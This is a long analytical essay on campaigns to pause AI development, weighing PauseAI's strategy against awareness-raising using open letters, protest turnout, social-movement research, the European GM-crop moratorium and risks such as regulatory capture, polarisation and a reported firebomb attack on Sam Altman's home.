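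The critic gave the scenario a probability of 0.5% by multiplying 50% for continued doubling, 10% for a warning shot (a serious but survivable AI incident) and 10% for a government response. Miller objected that the critic could not treat the last two as independent, because a government is much more likely to respond after such an incident than without one. He put the chance of a warning shot at 30%. If the chance of a response after one is 50%, the result is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 7.5%. That is fifteen times the critic's estimate, but both numbers rest on guesses, and Miller's scenario depends on a crisis that campaigners cannot bring about.

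Miller's other scenario is more modest and has better evidence behind it. PauseAI UK would have 10,000 volunteers who each give five hours a month, about 15 for each of Britain's 650 constituencies, and they would write to their MPs and attend meetings together. The experiments in Michigan and New Hampshire tested roughly this kind of pressure, with constituents contacting legislators about a particular bill. Miller puts the chance of reaching 10,000 such volunteers before AI transforms the world at 20% with current funding and 50% with ten staff. Starting from the 100 people who now turn up fairly reliably, that would take between six and seven doublings.

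### The Freeze AI walkout

Irreplaceable tried to grow faster by starting with organisations that already had members. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded the group, which launched in August 2026, according to KQED. Its walkout on October 20 demanded a freeze on AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on the technology. Congress could end that freeze by passing ordinary regulation, whereas PauseAI wants development to stop until researchers know how to make AI safe.

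About two months after its launch, the group held rallies in 50 American cities and college campuses. The crowds were small where reporters counted them. KQED saw about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports that dozens of students walked out at the State University of New York's campus in Purchase. If 25 to 50 people had come to each site, the total would have been 1,250 to 2,500. Since Irreplaceable's 18 partners include a large nurses' union, most of them seem to have endorsed the campaign without bringing many of their members to the rallies.

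Rallies in 50 places can still be more useful than one large march, because members of Congress answer to particular districts. Two dozen constituents who ask for a meeting might impress a representative more than a thousand strangers in another city. This advantage depends on whether constituents follow up the rally with calls and visits, which are the tactics the field experiments tested.

The protesters did not all want the same thing. Signs in San Francisco read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Students in New York told News 12 that they worried about entry-level jobs and about classmates who could no longer write an essay. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Fournes presented such differences as a strength in London in February, telling the crowd that people with many different concerns had all concluded that AI should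 slow down. A wide coalition does show politicians that the demand is not just one group's obsession. But unity in Tilly's sense requires agreeing on what to ask for, and Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes doubts that striking screenwriters, opponents of data centres and safety researchers could settle on a single goal. Without one, a representative who met the San Francisco protesters could offer them rules on water use instead of a pause.

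The walkout got same-day news coverage in California and New York. Its effect on Congress is harder to see, because Sanders and Casar's bill came first. Sanders's announcement of the bill was dated September 3, and Irreplaceable quoted it on the page that invited people to walk out. The protesters could not have caused the bill, but they could still help by persuading their representatives to support it.

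## Does demanding a pause help or hurt?

A single clear demand makes a campaign harder to placate with small concessions, but asking for a pause may drive away people who would have listened to the warning alone. Measuring the effect would require comparing two campaigns that differed only in the demand. The closest thing to that comparison happened by accident in spring 2023.

### The letter and the statement of 2023

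*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute in March 2023, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols.

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, announced a one-sentence statement in *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Its signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a law, a treaty or a pause. In *Statement on AI Risk*, CAIS says it kept the statement short to help people who found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks.

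| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | A six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | None |
| Length | About 600 words | 22 words |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |
| Scientists who signed | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton |
| Checks on signatures | False names got through at first | Email or personal contact |

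The letter and the statement differed most clearly in who signed them. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when Fortune (2023) reported on it and eventually reached 31,810, but the heads of the three leading laboratories, whose work it would have halted, did not sign it. They did sign the statement, which let campaigners point out that even the people building AI think it might cause extinction. Signing changed little for them, since all three went on training larger models.

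Signing the letter could also serve a signatory's own interests. Elon Musk, its most famous signatory, set up his own AI company that month, and a halt at OpenAI would have given him time to catch up. Two MIT researchers later questioned 37 of the experts who had signed. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, but hoped to raise awareness among developers, regulators and the public. The demand for a pause helped them do this by making the letter news.

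Both texts made headlines around the world, but some coverage of the letter focused on the letter itself. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explains that people shared the text on social media before its planned release, and that someone maliciously added names to the list of signatories. Some real signatories hedged their support. CAIS published its text later and avoided these problems.

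No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter, but its milder requests did better. The signatories had also asked governments to track large pools of computing power, and in October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Politicians found the statement easier to use. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Leaders can quote such a sentence without promising anything, so they are more willing to use it, but it may not lead to action.

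The statement may have worked better for reasons other than making no demand. The two texts also differed in length, in how carefully the organisers checked names, and in which risks they described. The letter covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. Circumstances had also changed by the time CAIS published its one-sentence statement. Hinton had left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely, and the White House and the British prime minister had both met the heads of the laboratories.

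The letter may also have affected how people received the statement two months later. Someone who thought a pause went too far could sign the milder text, perhaps more readily because the letter had made the subject respectable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* argues instead that the letter weakened the CAIS statement, and that opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about AI, as though they must all have wanted a pause in 2023. Mowshowitz, a blogger who fears extinction from AI himself, declined to sign the letter and was glad at first that it existed, but now thinks he was wrong to be glad. His change of mind is some evidence that the letter did harm, because he shares the signatories' fear, but he doesn't measure the damage, and opponents might have mocked the warning anyway.

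### A bigger demand with more signatures

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. In *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, CAIS describes the new text as both a statement of consensus and a call for action.

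More people have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence than the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, even though a prohibition sounds more drastic. Mowshowitz counted 32,214 names when he wrote about the newer call, which is already more than the 2023 letter has today, and the institute's list of letters now shows 134,015. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon among the first signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds evangelical leaders, five Nobel laureates and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Hinton signed too, though he had not signed the 2023 letter. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the call for a prohibition.

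Together, the three texts suggest that demanding a pause mainly loses a campaign the support of the people whose work it would restrict. That loss matters, but a campaign against frontier AI development is unlikely to keep their support anyway. The evidence is weak because AI's large advances by 2025 and the institute's recruitment of celebrities may also have affected support.

The wording also helped, because someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away could sign without wanting any company to stop its current work. Russell said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. On that reading, many signatories may have wanted something closer to strict regulation than to the halt PauseAI demands.

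Vague wording makes it easier for opponents to describe the worst version of a demand. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, objected that a worldwide prohibition would need a global body with almost unchecked power. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and then work out how to reach it. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that a ban on child labour is far easier to enforce.

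Softening a demand doesn't always reassure its critics. Ball also said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had said only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The condition "until proven safe" bothered him because he did not see how research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he assumed that the organisers had added the condition to win over people like Ball.

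The same prohibition appears in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders have endorsed. *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces the text, in which the prohibition is one of many clauses, between one on human control of AI and one on an off switch. A union can therefore endorse the declaration because of what it promises workers. This suggests that mainstream groups will tolerate the demand, but it doesn't show that they would campaign for it.

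### What a demand adds to a warning

One argument for demanding a pause is that it shows the speaker means what he says. Someone who warns that AI could kill everyone and then asks for a reporting rule sounds as if he doesn't quite believe the warning. Nate Soares makes a related point in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argues that if people who fear extinction seem ashamed of the belief, listeners will treat it as shameful too, and that listeners are more likely to take the danger seriously when it is presented as an obvious and serious problem. He tells people in AI policy to say what they believe, even when a milder worry seems easier to sell.

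Soares's advice is mostly about honesty and manner, so someone presenting an explainer video could follow all of it without asking for a pause. It supports demanding a pause only for people who already think one is necessary, because they would be hiding part of their view if they didn't ask for it. Someone who is worried about AI but unsure what to do about it can speak just as plainly and admit the uncertainty.

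A demand can also make the warning less believable. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay tested this for climate change in *Solution Aversion* (2014). They gave Americans the same scientific claim about rising temperatures, but proposed either government regulation or the free market as the solution. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the claim when the solution was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. Democrats' answers hardly changed. This was a small experiment on a subject that already divided the parties, but it isolates the effect of a demand on belief, which none of the open letters can do. It implies that people who dislike strong government or fear losing to China may deny the danger from AI to avoid the pause.

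This has not obviously happened with AI so far. Yudkowsky's article in Time made the most extreme demand of any item the Existential Risk Observatory tested, yet it raised estimates of extinction risk the most. The Observatory did not compare Republicans with Democrats, though, and the effect Campbell and Kay found could grow if a pause becomes one party's position.

Campaigners also say that a demand gives people something to do, but a speaker can ask people to email politicians about AI risk without naming a policy, as Siliconversations did. Naming one helps mostly later, when a politician asks what the sender wants.

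The psychologist Geoffrey Miller supports the pause campaign for another reason. He considers regulation slow and weak, and thinks the campaign will do more good by stigmatising the AI industry, which would deprive it of funding, talent, status and public support. He thinks the demand can succeed even if no government adopts it, because campaigners who call for a pause are also telling people that the work is wrong.

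Stigma could matter a great deal in an industry that depends on a few sought-after researchers. But campaigners can attack companies without demanding a pause. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised an attack on a single company for trying to build AI that improves itself. Miller's argument therefore supports confronting the industry more than it supports any particular policy. Stigma might work badly, though, if the researchers who care most about public opinion are the ones who leave.

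### Is a pause good policy but bad politics?

Stephen Clare, who works on AI policy, argued in 2023 that people who fear AI should learn from opponents of housebuilding. The most effective of these in England is the Campaign to Protect Rural England, whose name doesn't mention stopping housebuilding. Its campaigns in the 1940s helped shape a planning system in which developers need permission to build, and councils often refuse it or attach costly conditions. The campaigners stopped a great deal of building by asking for things that few people oppose, such as protecting the countryside.

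Instead of a pause, Clare proposes making companies prove to regulators that a new model is safe before releasing it, and perhaps before training it. He also suggests independent safety audits, ethics reviews, public reports on risks and compensation for people who lose their jobs to automation. He thinks this would be easier to pass than a pause and closer to what most people worried about AI want, because they hope to have advanced AI eventually. Polls lend him some support. Rethink Priorities found that 70% of Americans favoured regulating AI roughly as the government regulates medicines, far more than favoured a pause.

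But such a rule may amount to a pause. If nobody knows how to prove that a superintelligent system is safe, a regulator who takes the rule seriously must refuse every application to build one. PauseAI already wants to halt development only until people know how to do it safely, so in principle the two proposals can be the same. Whether they are the same in practice depends on the standard of proof. A regulator who accepts a few tests and a signed report would let companies carry on much as before, and one who inspects models only before release would not stop a company from training a dangerous system and using it internally.

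Clare's approach is attractive because politicians can support it without thinking about extinction, but for the same reason they may weaken it without noticing that they have removed something important. A demand for a pause is harder to weaken quietly, because everyone can see whether the companies have stopped. If campaigners ask for proof of safety while privately expecting that no one can provide it, opponents will also accuse them, with some justification, of seeking a ban by stealth. Campaigners can avoid the accusation by saying openly that a company that cannot prove safety must stop, but they then lose some of the political advantage.

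A related alternative is to test models and stop only if the tests find dangerous abilities. Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory replied that the choice between tests and a pause is mostly about timing, since a failed test would have to lead to a pause anyway. He doubted that governments could arrange a pause at the last moment, when they would still need to win public support and sign international agreements. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* makes the same point by asking people who prefer transparency and audits what they would do if an audit showed that a system was too dangerous. This is a good argument for preparing a pause and telling the public that one may be necessary, but it doesn't show that an immediate pause is the best slogan.

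Housing is also an unusual case. Builders are much weaker than AI companies, and governments don't see housebuilding as a race against rival countries. English planning law worked over decades, which may be too slow for AI. Opponents of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, by contrast, said openly that they were against the technology, and often won.

### Does an extreme demand make moderate ones look reasonable?

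Demanding a pause may help even if the demand fails, because it could make milder rules look sensible by comparison. This is one form of the radical flank effect, in which a movement's more radical groups change support for its moderate ones. PauseAI US expects most of its impact to come from such a shift.

Supporters of demanding a pause often point to Extinction Rebellion, whose protests may have made Britain's net-zero law easier to pass but did not start the process. Ministers asked their climate advisers about a net-zero date in October 2018, about two weeks before the group announced its campaign outside Parliament. Extinction Rebellion demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025. In June 2019, two months after the group's large protests in London, Parliament adopted a target of 2050.

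*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one on the animal rights movement and the other on the climate movement. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The moderate group's description stayed the same, but the researchers varied whether the other group was radical. People supported the moderate group more when the other group was radical. The contrast made the moderate group seem less extreme, so people identified with it more.

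Simpson and colleagues tested radical tactics, such as destroying property, separately from a radical agenda, and found that only the tactics made moderate groups more popular. PauseAI combines lawful marches with a far-reaching demand. If the finding carries over to AI, the demand for a pause will do little by itself to make moderate groups more popular. A group that broke the law would be more likely to have that effect, but in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics reduce support for the movement that uses them.

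Markus Ostarek and colleagues looked for the effect outside the laboratory in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. YouGov surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 1,400 people before and after the protests. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%.

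This study is more realistic than an online experiment, but it is weaker evidence of causation because the researchers could not control who heard about the blockade. A growing interest in the climate might have led someone both to notice Just Stop Oil and to warm to Friends of the Earth. It is also another study of disruptive tactics. Neither this study nor the experiments tested whether legislators became more willing to pass a moderate law, which is what matters most to a campaign for a treaty.

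In *Press Play To Continue*, written in spring 2026, the policy analyst Anton Leicht doubts that the radical flank effect applies to AI politics at all. He argues that a radical flank helps only if there are moderates who share its aims and want softer means. But when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres, the moderate Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked it within hours, with words such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht expects other politicians to condemn the pause because that is an easy way to show that their own proposals are not anti-technology.

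Leicht adds that AI differs from climate change, where almost any cut in emissions helps. He thinks moderates who borrow from the pause movement are likely to take up its popular worries about jobs and leave out extinction, and that a watered-down pause could be worse than none. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that campaigners build awareness of the danger and support for many policies, including controls built into AI chips. It adds that a movement against AI is forming anyway, so people who fear extinction should join and steer it. Leicht agreed in the comments that the movement will form, but he doubts that they can steer it precisely enough and fears that they will damage their reputation by trying.

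Leicht is right that a flank needs moderates, but by autumn 2026 there were more moderates than he had found in Congress that spring. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls from world leaders at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but insisted that the situation required practical solutions. Those leaders wanted a softer version of what pause campaigners want. The year's AI incidents are more likely than PauseAI's demand to have changed their tone. Still, politicians who want something between doing nothing and a full halt can now find others who want the same.

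AIPI's finding that most voters prefer guardrails to a ban is consistent with either view. Mentioning a ban may have made guardrails look moderate, or voters may just like guardrails. To tell the two apart, AIPI would have had to ask some voters about guardrails without mentioning a ban.

### What happened with genetically modified crops

European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are the best historical evidence that an outright demand can succeed. In the mid-1980s few Europeans knew what the technology was, and until 1990 there were almost no rules for it. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 51% to 81% in Greece. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. The British supermarket chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in 1998, and other large chains followed. In June 1999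 five member states said they would block new approvals, which began a moratorium that lasted for years. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

Activists achieved this even though the industry was rich and GM food had caused no disaster. They openly opposed the crops, calling them "Frankenfoods" and Monsanto "Monsatan", and presented GM food as an injustice that powerful firms were imposing on everyone else. Many of their protests were small. So an uncompromising demand can work politically, even when experts think the danger is exaggerated.

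Luck also played a large part, however. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease could probably infect people, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither had anything to do with GM crops, but both made Europeans more suspicious of what scientists and officials were doing to food and animals, and activists were ready to use that suspicion. It is hard to say how much of the change came from the activists' demand, how much from their anger at Monsanto, and how much from mad cow disease.

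AI campaigners also lack several advantages that GM protesters had. Shoppers lost almost nothing when supermarkets removed GM food, whereas many people use AI every day and would notice if its progress stopped. Supermarkets had a quick commercial reason to give in. Green parties were in some national governments, and European rules let a few determined countries hold up approvals for the whole bloc. AI campaigners have no comparable group of governing parties supporting them.

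The most important difference is that the campaign against GM crops could succeed in Europe alone. Activists wanted to keep the crops out of European fields and shops, and they did, even though American farmers went on planting them. A pause only in Europe would do little to reduce the risk of extinction if companies in the United States and China kept building more capable systems. The history therefore gives some reason to think protesters can win a national moratorium, but little guidance on how to turn one into a treaty between rival countries.

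## How each strategy could make things worse

A national moratorium without a treaty might be more dangerous than no moratorium. Raising awareness could also do harm, for example by persuading investors that AI will be powerful enough to make them a fortune. Some of these harms have already happened, while others are only plausible.

### A pause that covers too little

People who campaign for a full pause may get a partial one. In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) writes that the whole world would pause if it were up to him, but he is unsure whether a partial pause would help. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully.

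If only some countries pause, researchers can move to the others, where developers may be less careful. If the rules have large loopholes, companies worried about the danger will hold back while the rest continue at full speed. Karnofsky thinks worried people might leave AI development even if the campaign produces no useful law.

A ban on large training runs could also lead to a sudden jump in the scale of training when it ends. If better algorithms and chips together cut the cost of training to a third each year, and a three-year ban doesn't restrict research on either, the same budget will buy 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as much training after the ban. Without the ban, companies would have reached that scale in smaller steps, and researchers could have studied the systems built along the way.

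The ban would also give safety researchers three more years, which could be worth the jump if they can learn what they need from existing systems. And governments can end a pause gradually. Karnofsky's ideal pause would cover chips and algorithms as well as training runs. Companies would then advance a little at a time and stop again whenever the next step might be catastrophic.

PauseAI responds that it asks only for a binding international treaty. This is a weak safeguard, because legislators may pass something other than what campaigners ask for. The bill from Sanders and Casar, for example, would be an American law. PauseAI also has no organised presence in Asia, so it mainly puts pressure on Western governments. Da Rui and Fournes want to expand there, and they point out that leading Chinese scientists have repeatedly signed warnings about catastrophic risk. In 2025 China also added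 loss of control to the risks covered by its AI safety framework. But Da Rui and Fournes also mention reports of a $295 billion Chinese plan for data centres, so it is hard to predict how China would respond to a Western pause.

A national pause could still be better than none. Karnofsky thought that an American law capping the size of training runs would probably be good if it had broad public support, even without foreign partners or limits on chips, because it would show other governments how serious the danger was. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgement, and no country has tried such a pause. But if he is right, whether a national pause does good depends largely on public support, which campaigners are trying to build.

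### When other people steer the movement

A movement can create political pressure without controlling what politicians do with it. A commenter on da Rui and Fournes's post passed on an objection, from a private group chat, that experienced political operators will take over whatever pressure amateurs create. The commenter's example was the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress set it up in 1887 to protect the public from railroad companies, but the railroads may have ended up using it to suppress competition. In 1935 Congress gave the commission power over interstate trucking, the railroads' new rival. Historians still disagree about how much the railroads influenced the commission.

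AI companies could similarly set up a body to regulate themselves and get it a seat on the panel that decides which research to allow. They could then block everyone else's research and continue their own under an exemption for safety work. The commenter takes this danger seriously but still supports campaigning for a halt. Another commenter replied that even a captured regulator would leave fewer companies racing than no regulator would. That may be true, but the remaining companies would be richer and harder to regulate later.

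PauseAI replied that it can guard against a takeover by making its demand clear, so that people notice when someone tampers with it, and by having allied policy groups look for loopholes in a proposal before it becomes law. It also relies on its volunteers to be suspicious. When one suggested guidelines for ethical investment in AI, a colleague who had campaigned on climate change warned within minutes that companies could set up a sham scheme, and gave examples from greenwashing.

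These safeguards protect PauseAI better than they protect the legislation it campaigns for. PauseAI can withdraw its name from a chapter that strays from its aims, but it has no similar power over a senator who adds an exemption to a bill.

AI companies can also spend far more than campaigners on turning public worry into votes. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First, a political network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores in a congressional primary in June 2026. That is roughly 25 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and Anthropic may sincerely want them too, so its backing does not prove capture. But a company that PauseAI wants to stop already has much more money than PauseAI to influence what "AI safety" means in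 an election.

### Could AI become a party issue?

In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so if one party turns against a pause, it can block the treaty. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators divide more sharply along party lines over proposals that a president has taken up, even when the subject has little to do with ideology. If President Trump adopted PauseAI's suggestion of a treaty with China, he might therefore win over Republicans and lose Democrats.

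There are already some signs of polarisation. The American politicians who have introduced bills for a halt, such as Sanders, Casar and Ocasio-Cortez, are on the left. Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast. Blue Rose Research found that populist messages about AI win votes for Democrats, which gives the party a reason to make AI its own issue. PauseAI tries to avoid this by staying nonpartisan and choosing language that people across the political mainstream can accept. More than half of Republicans also think AI is moving too fast, so PauseAI has an audience in both parties.

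Industry money has not yet split the parties either. Stan reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races in 2026. Leading the Future, the largest network, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Leading the Future and Public First both have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans.

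Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Bores said afterwards the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Since the industry attacked a co-author of a fairly moderate law, campaigners would probably still face its opposition if they dropped the demand for a pause.

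The spending may even have helped the other side. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. The election results are less clear evidence, because most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, and voters may simply have been turning against Republicans.

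### Violence and the movement's name

Early on 10 April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's San Francisco home with a firebomb. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. Officials say he had written a document that opposed AI and threatened Altman, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged* (2026).

The suspect had used PauseAI's public server on the chat platform Discord. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he posted 34 messages there over about two years, attended no events and had no role in the group. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. In *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, the investor Garry Tan still blamed PauseAI's side, calling the suspect a "PauseAI member" and the attack the predictable result of an ideology.

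This was the second alarm in five months. The first came in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of Stop AI, another protest group, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that both of Stop AI's founders were once involved in PauseAI. Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and has always been nonviolent.

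Researchers disagree about whether warnings of extinction lead to violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, replied that people often confuse groups that want regulation with those that want to destroy technology. He thinks ignoring people's concerns can also push some of them towards extremism. Two cases are too few to settle this, and neither researcher can say what the two men would have done without the warnings.

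People can become desperate about AI for reasons other than the risk of extinction. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports that experts partly blame people who promote AI as inevitable and disruptive. The Soufan Center (2026), which studies extremism, found that much of the anti-AI commentary it looked at was about wealth, jobs and electricity prices. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) argues that AI creates conditions that have led to political violence before, such as upheaval in the labour market, though the argument is theoretical. Violence might therefore continue even if nobody mentioned extinction.

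PauseAI argues that a peaceful movement makes violence less likely, because frightened people would otherwise act alone, with nobody urging restraint. This is plausible, but the April case shows that a group can keep talk of violence off its forum without preventing violence. The suspect asked on Stop AI's forum whether he would be banned for talking about violence. Members said he would, and he stopped posting. Months later, according to prosecutors, he attacked Altman's home.

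Awareness-raisers also risk frightening someone into violence, although a group with members is easier to blame for it. The presenter of an explainer video has even less chance of noticing such a person than a group does, because he never meets most of his viewers. Weiss-Blatt's criticism was aimed partly at Yudkowsky, whose book anyone can read without joining a group.

The attack does not seem to have damaged the movement for long, given that sign-ups to PauseAI UK surged five months later. But if someone claiming to act for PauseAI killed a researcher, politicians might refuse to meet its volunteers.

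### When the disaster does not come

Campaigners can lose credibility if they warn of a catastrophe and it doesn't happen. How much they should lose depends on what they predicted. Someone who gives catastrophe a 10% chance over ten years, spread evenly, should put the probability of three years without one at 0.9^(3/10), or 97%, so three such years are almost no evidence against the warning. A campaigner who predicts a 50% chance within three years should lose far more trust if nothing happens in that time, because a sceptic who was certain nothing would happen gave that outcome twice the probability.

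The public may not do this calculation. Laboratories have trained models far beyond GPT-4, and beyond PauseAI's old limit of 10^25 operations, without a catastrophe, and opponents still mock the 2023 letter. Awareness-raisers have taken a similar risk with *AI 2027*. The scenario has a year in its title, and the 80,000 Hours video about it was popular, so many viewers may remember the date if 2027 passes without a catastrophe.

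False alarms can make people ignore later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. AI warnings are different because they rarely concern a specific place and time, and they don't require people to take shelter.

So far, repeated warnings have not dulled the public's attention to AI. Spontaneous awareness rose in every wave of the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, though the incidents of 2026 probably helped. If the next few years are calmer, campaigners may learn how long the public will keep listening.

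### Warnings that feed the race

Some people who heard that AI could be extremely dangerous concluded that they should build it first. The founders of the leading AI companies were among the first to take warnings about superintelligence seriously. In February 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in general AI, helping DeepMind find funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but OpenAI's founders did present it as a safer alternative to Google. Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety.

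Governments can draw the same conclusion. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence. The international AI summits also changed direction. Britain held the first in 2023 to discuss safety, but President Macron used the 2025 summit in Paris to promote €109 billion of investment in France. This is only weak evidence that warnings made governments race, because ChatGPT's success had already shown them how valuable AI might be.

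Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, argued that the public had already learned how powerful AI could be. ChatGPT had spread faster than any app before it, and OpenAI openly said it wanted to build AI that would transform everyone's lives. He is probably right about investors, who don't need an awareness campaign to learn about an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Governments are a greater concern, since some could still spend far more on AI than they do now.

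Awareness-raisers can reduce this danger by explaining that whoever builds superintelligence may lose control of it. A minister who hears only that AI will be enormously powerful has a reason to want it before a rival gets it, but that reason is much weaker if the minister also believes that nobody could control it. Pause campaigners need to make the same point, because they also describe AI as immensely powerful.

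### Fear with nowhere to go

If people believe that AI may kill them and that they can do nothing about it, they may try not to think about it. Da Rui and Fournes consider this fatalism a major reason the race continues, because nobody tries to stop it when enough people think nobody can. Jain's poll, in which most voters who expected extinction did not list AI among their top two issues, is consistent with fatalism. But those voters may also have thought extinction was far away, or not really believed it would happen.

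Research on frightening messages is fairly reassuring. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined studies with more than 27,000 participants in total. It found that such messages usually changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction, worked better when they told people they could do something about the danger, and backfired in none of the circumstances examined. However, the studies were mostly about dangers such as disease, where a person can get vaccinated or stop smoking. Nobody can protect their family from superintelligence alone, so fatalism may be more of a problem for AI. Pause campaigners and awareness-raisers can both reduce it by giving frightened people something to do.

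There is better evidence for the worry that an alarmed public will support the wrong rules. Stan reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the 2026 midterms. Voters had something concrete to oppose, but these votes do little to reduce the risk of extinction if developers build elsewhere.

Public pressure can also distort safety work inside companies. In 2023, one safety researcher argued against public campaigns for a pause because laboratories would put more effort into looking safe and less into difficult technical research that outsiders cannot easily judge. This is conjecture, and companies without public pressure might do less safety work of either kind. If companies do shift their effort this way, pause campaigners have some protection, because an impressive safety report would not meet their demand for a pause.

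### Which harms could be undone?

Da Rui and Fournes list five ways their movement could fail, and say how easily it could recover from each.

| Failure | PauseAI's main safeguard | Reversible, according to PauseAI? |
|---|---|---|
| The campaign looks Western and one-sided, feeding fears that China will win | Ask for a treaty and expand in Asia | Yes |
| People see the movement as anti-technology | Keep the message positive and avoid general anti-AI groups | Yes, but slowly |
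| Outsiders capture it, or it drifts from its mission | A shared charter, and a name that chapters can lose | Yes |
| People associate it with violence | Reject violence and publicly break with anyone who advocates it | Only if PauseAI acts fast |
| It takes money and attention from better work | Find new donors, and shrink or merge if necessary | Yes |

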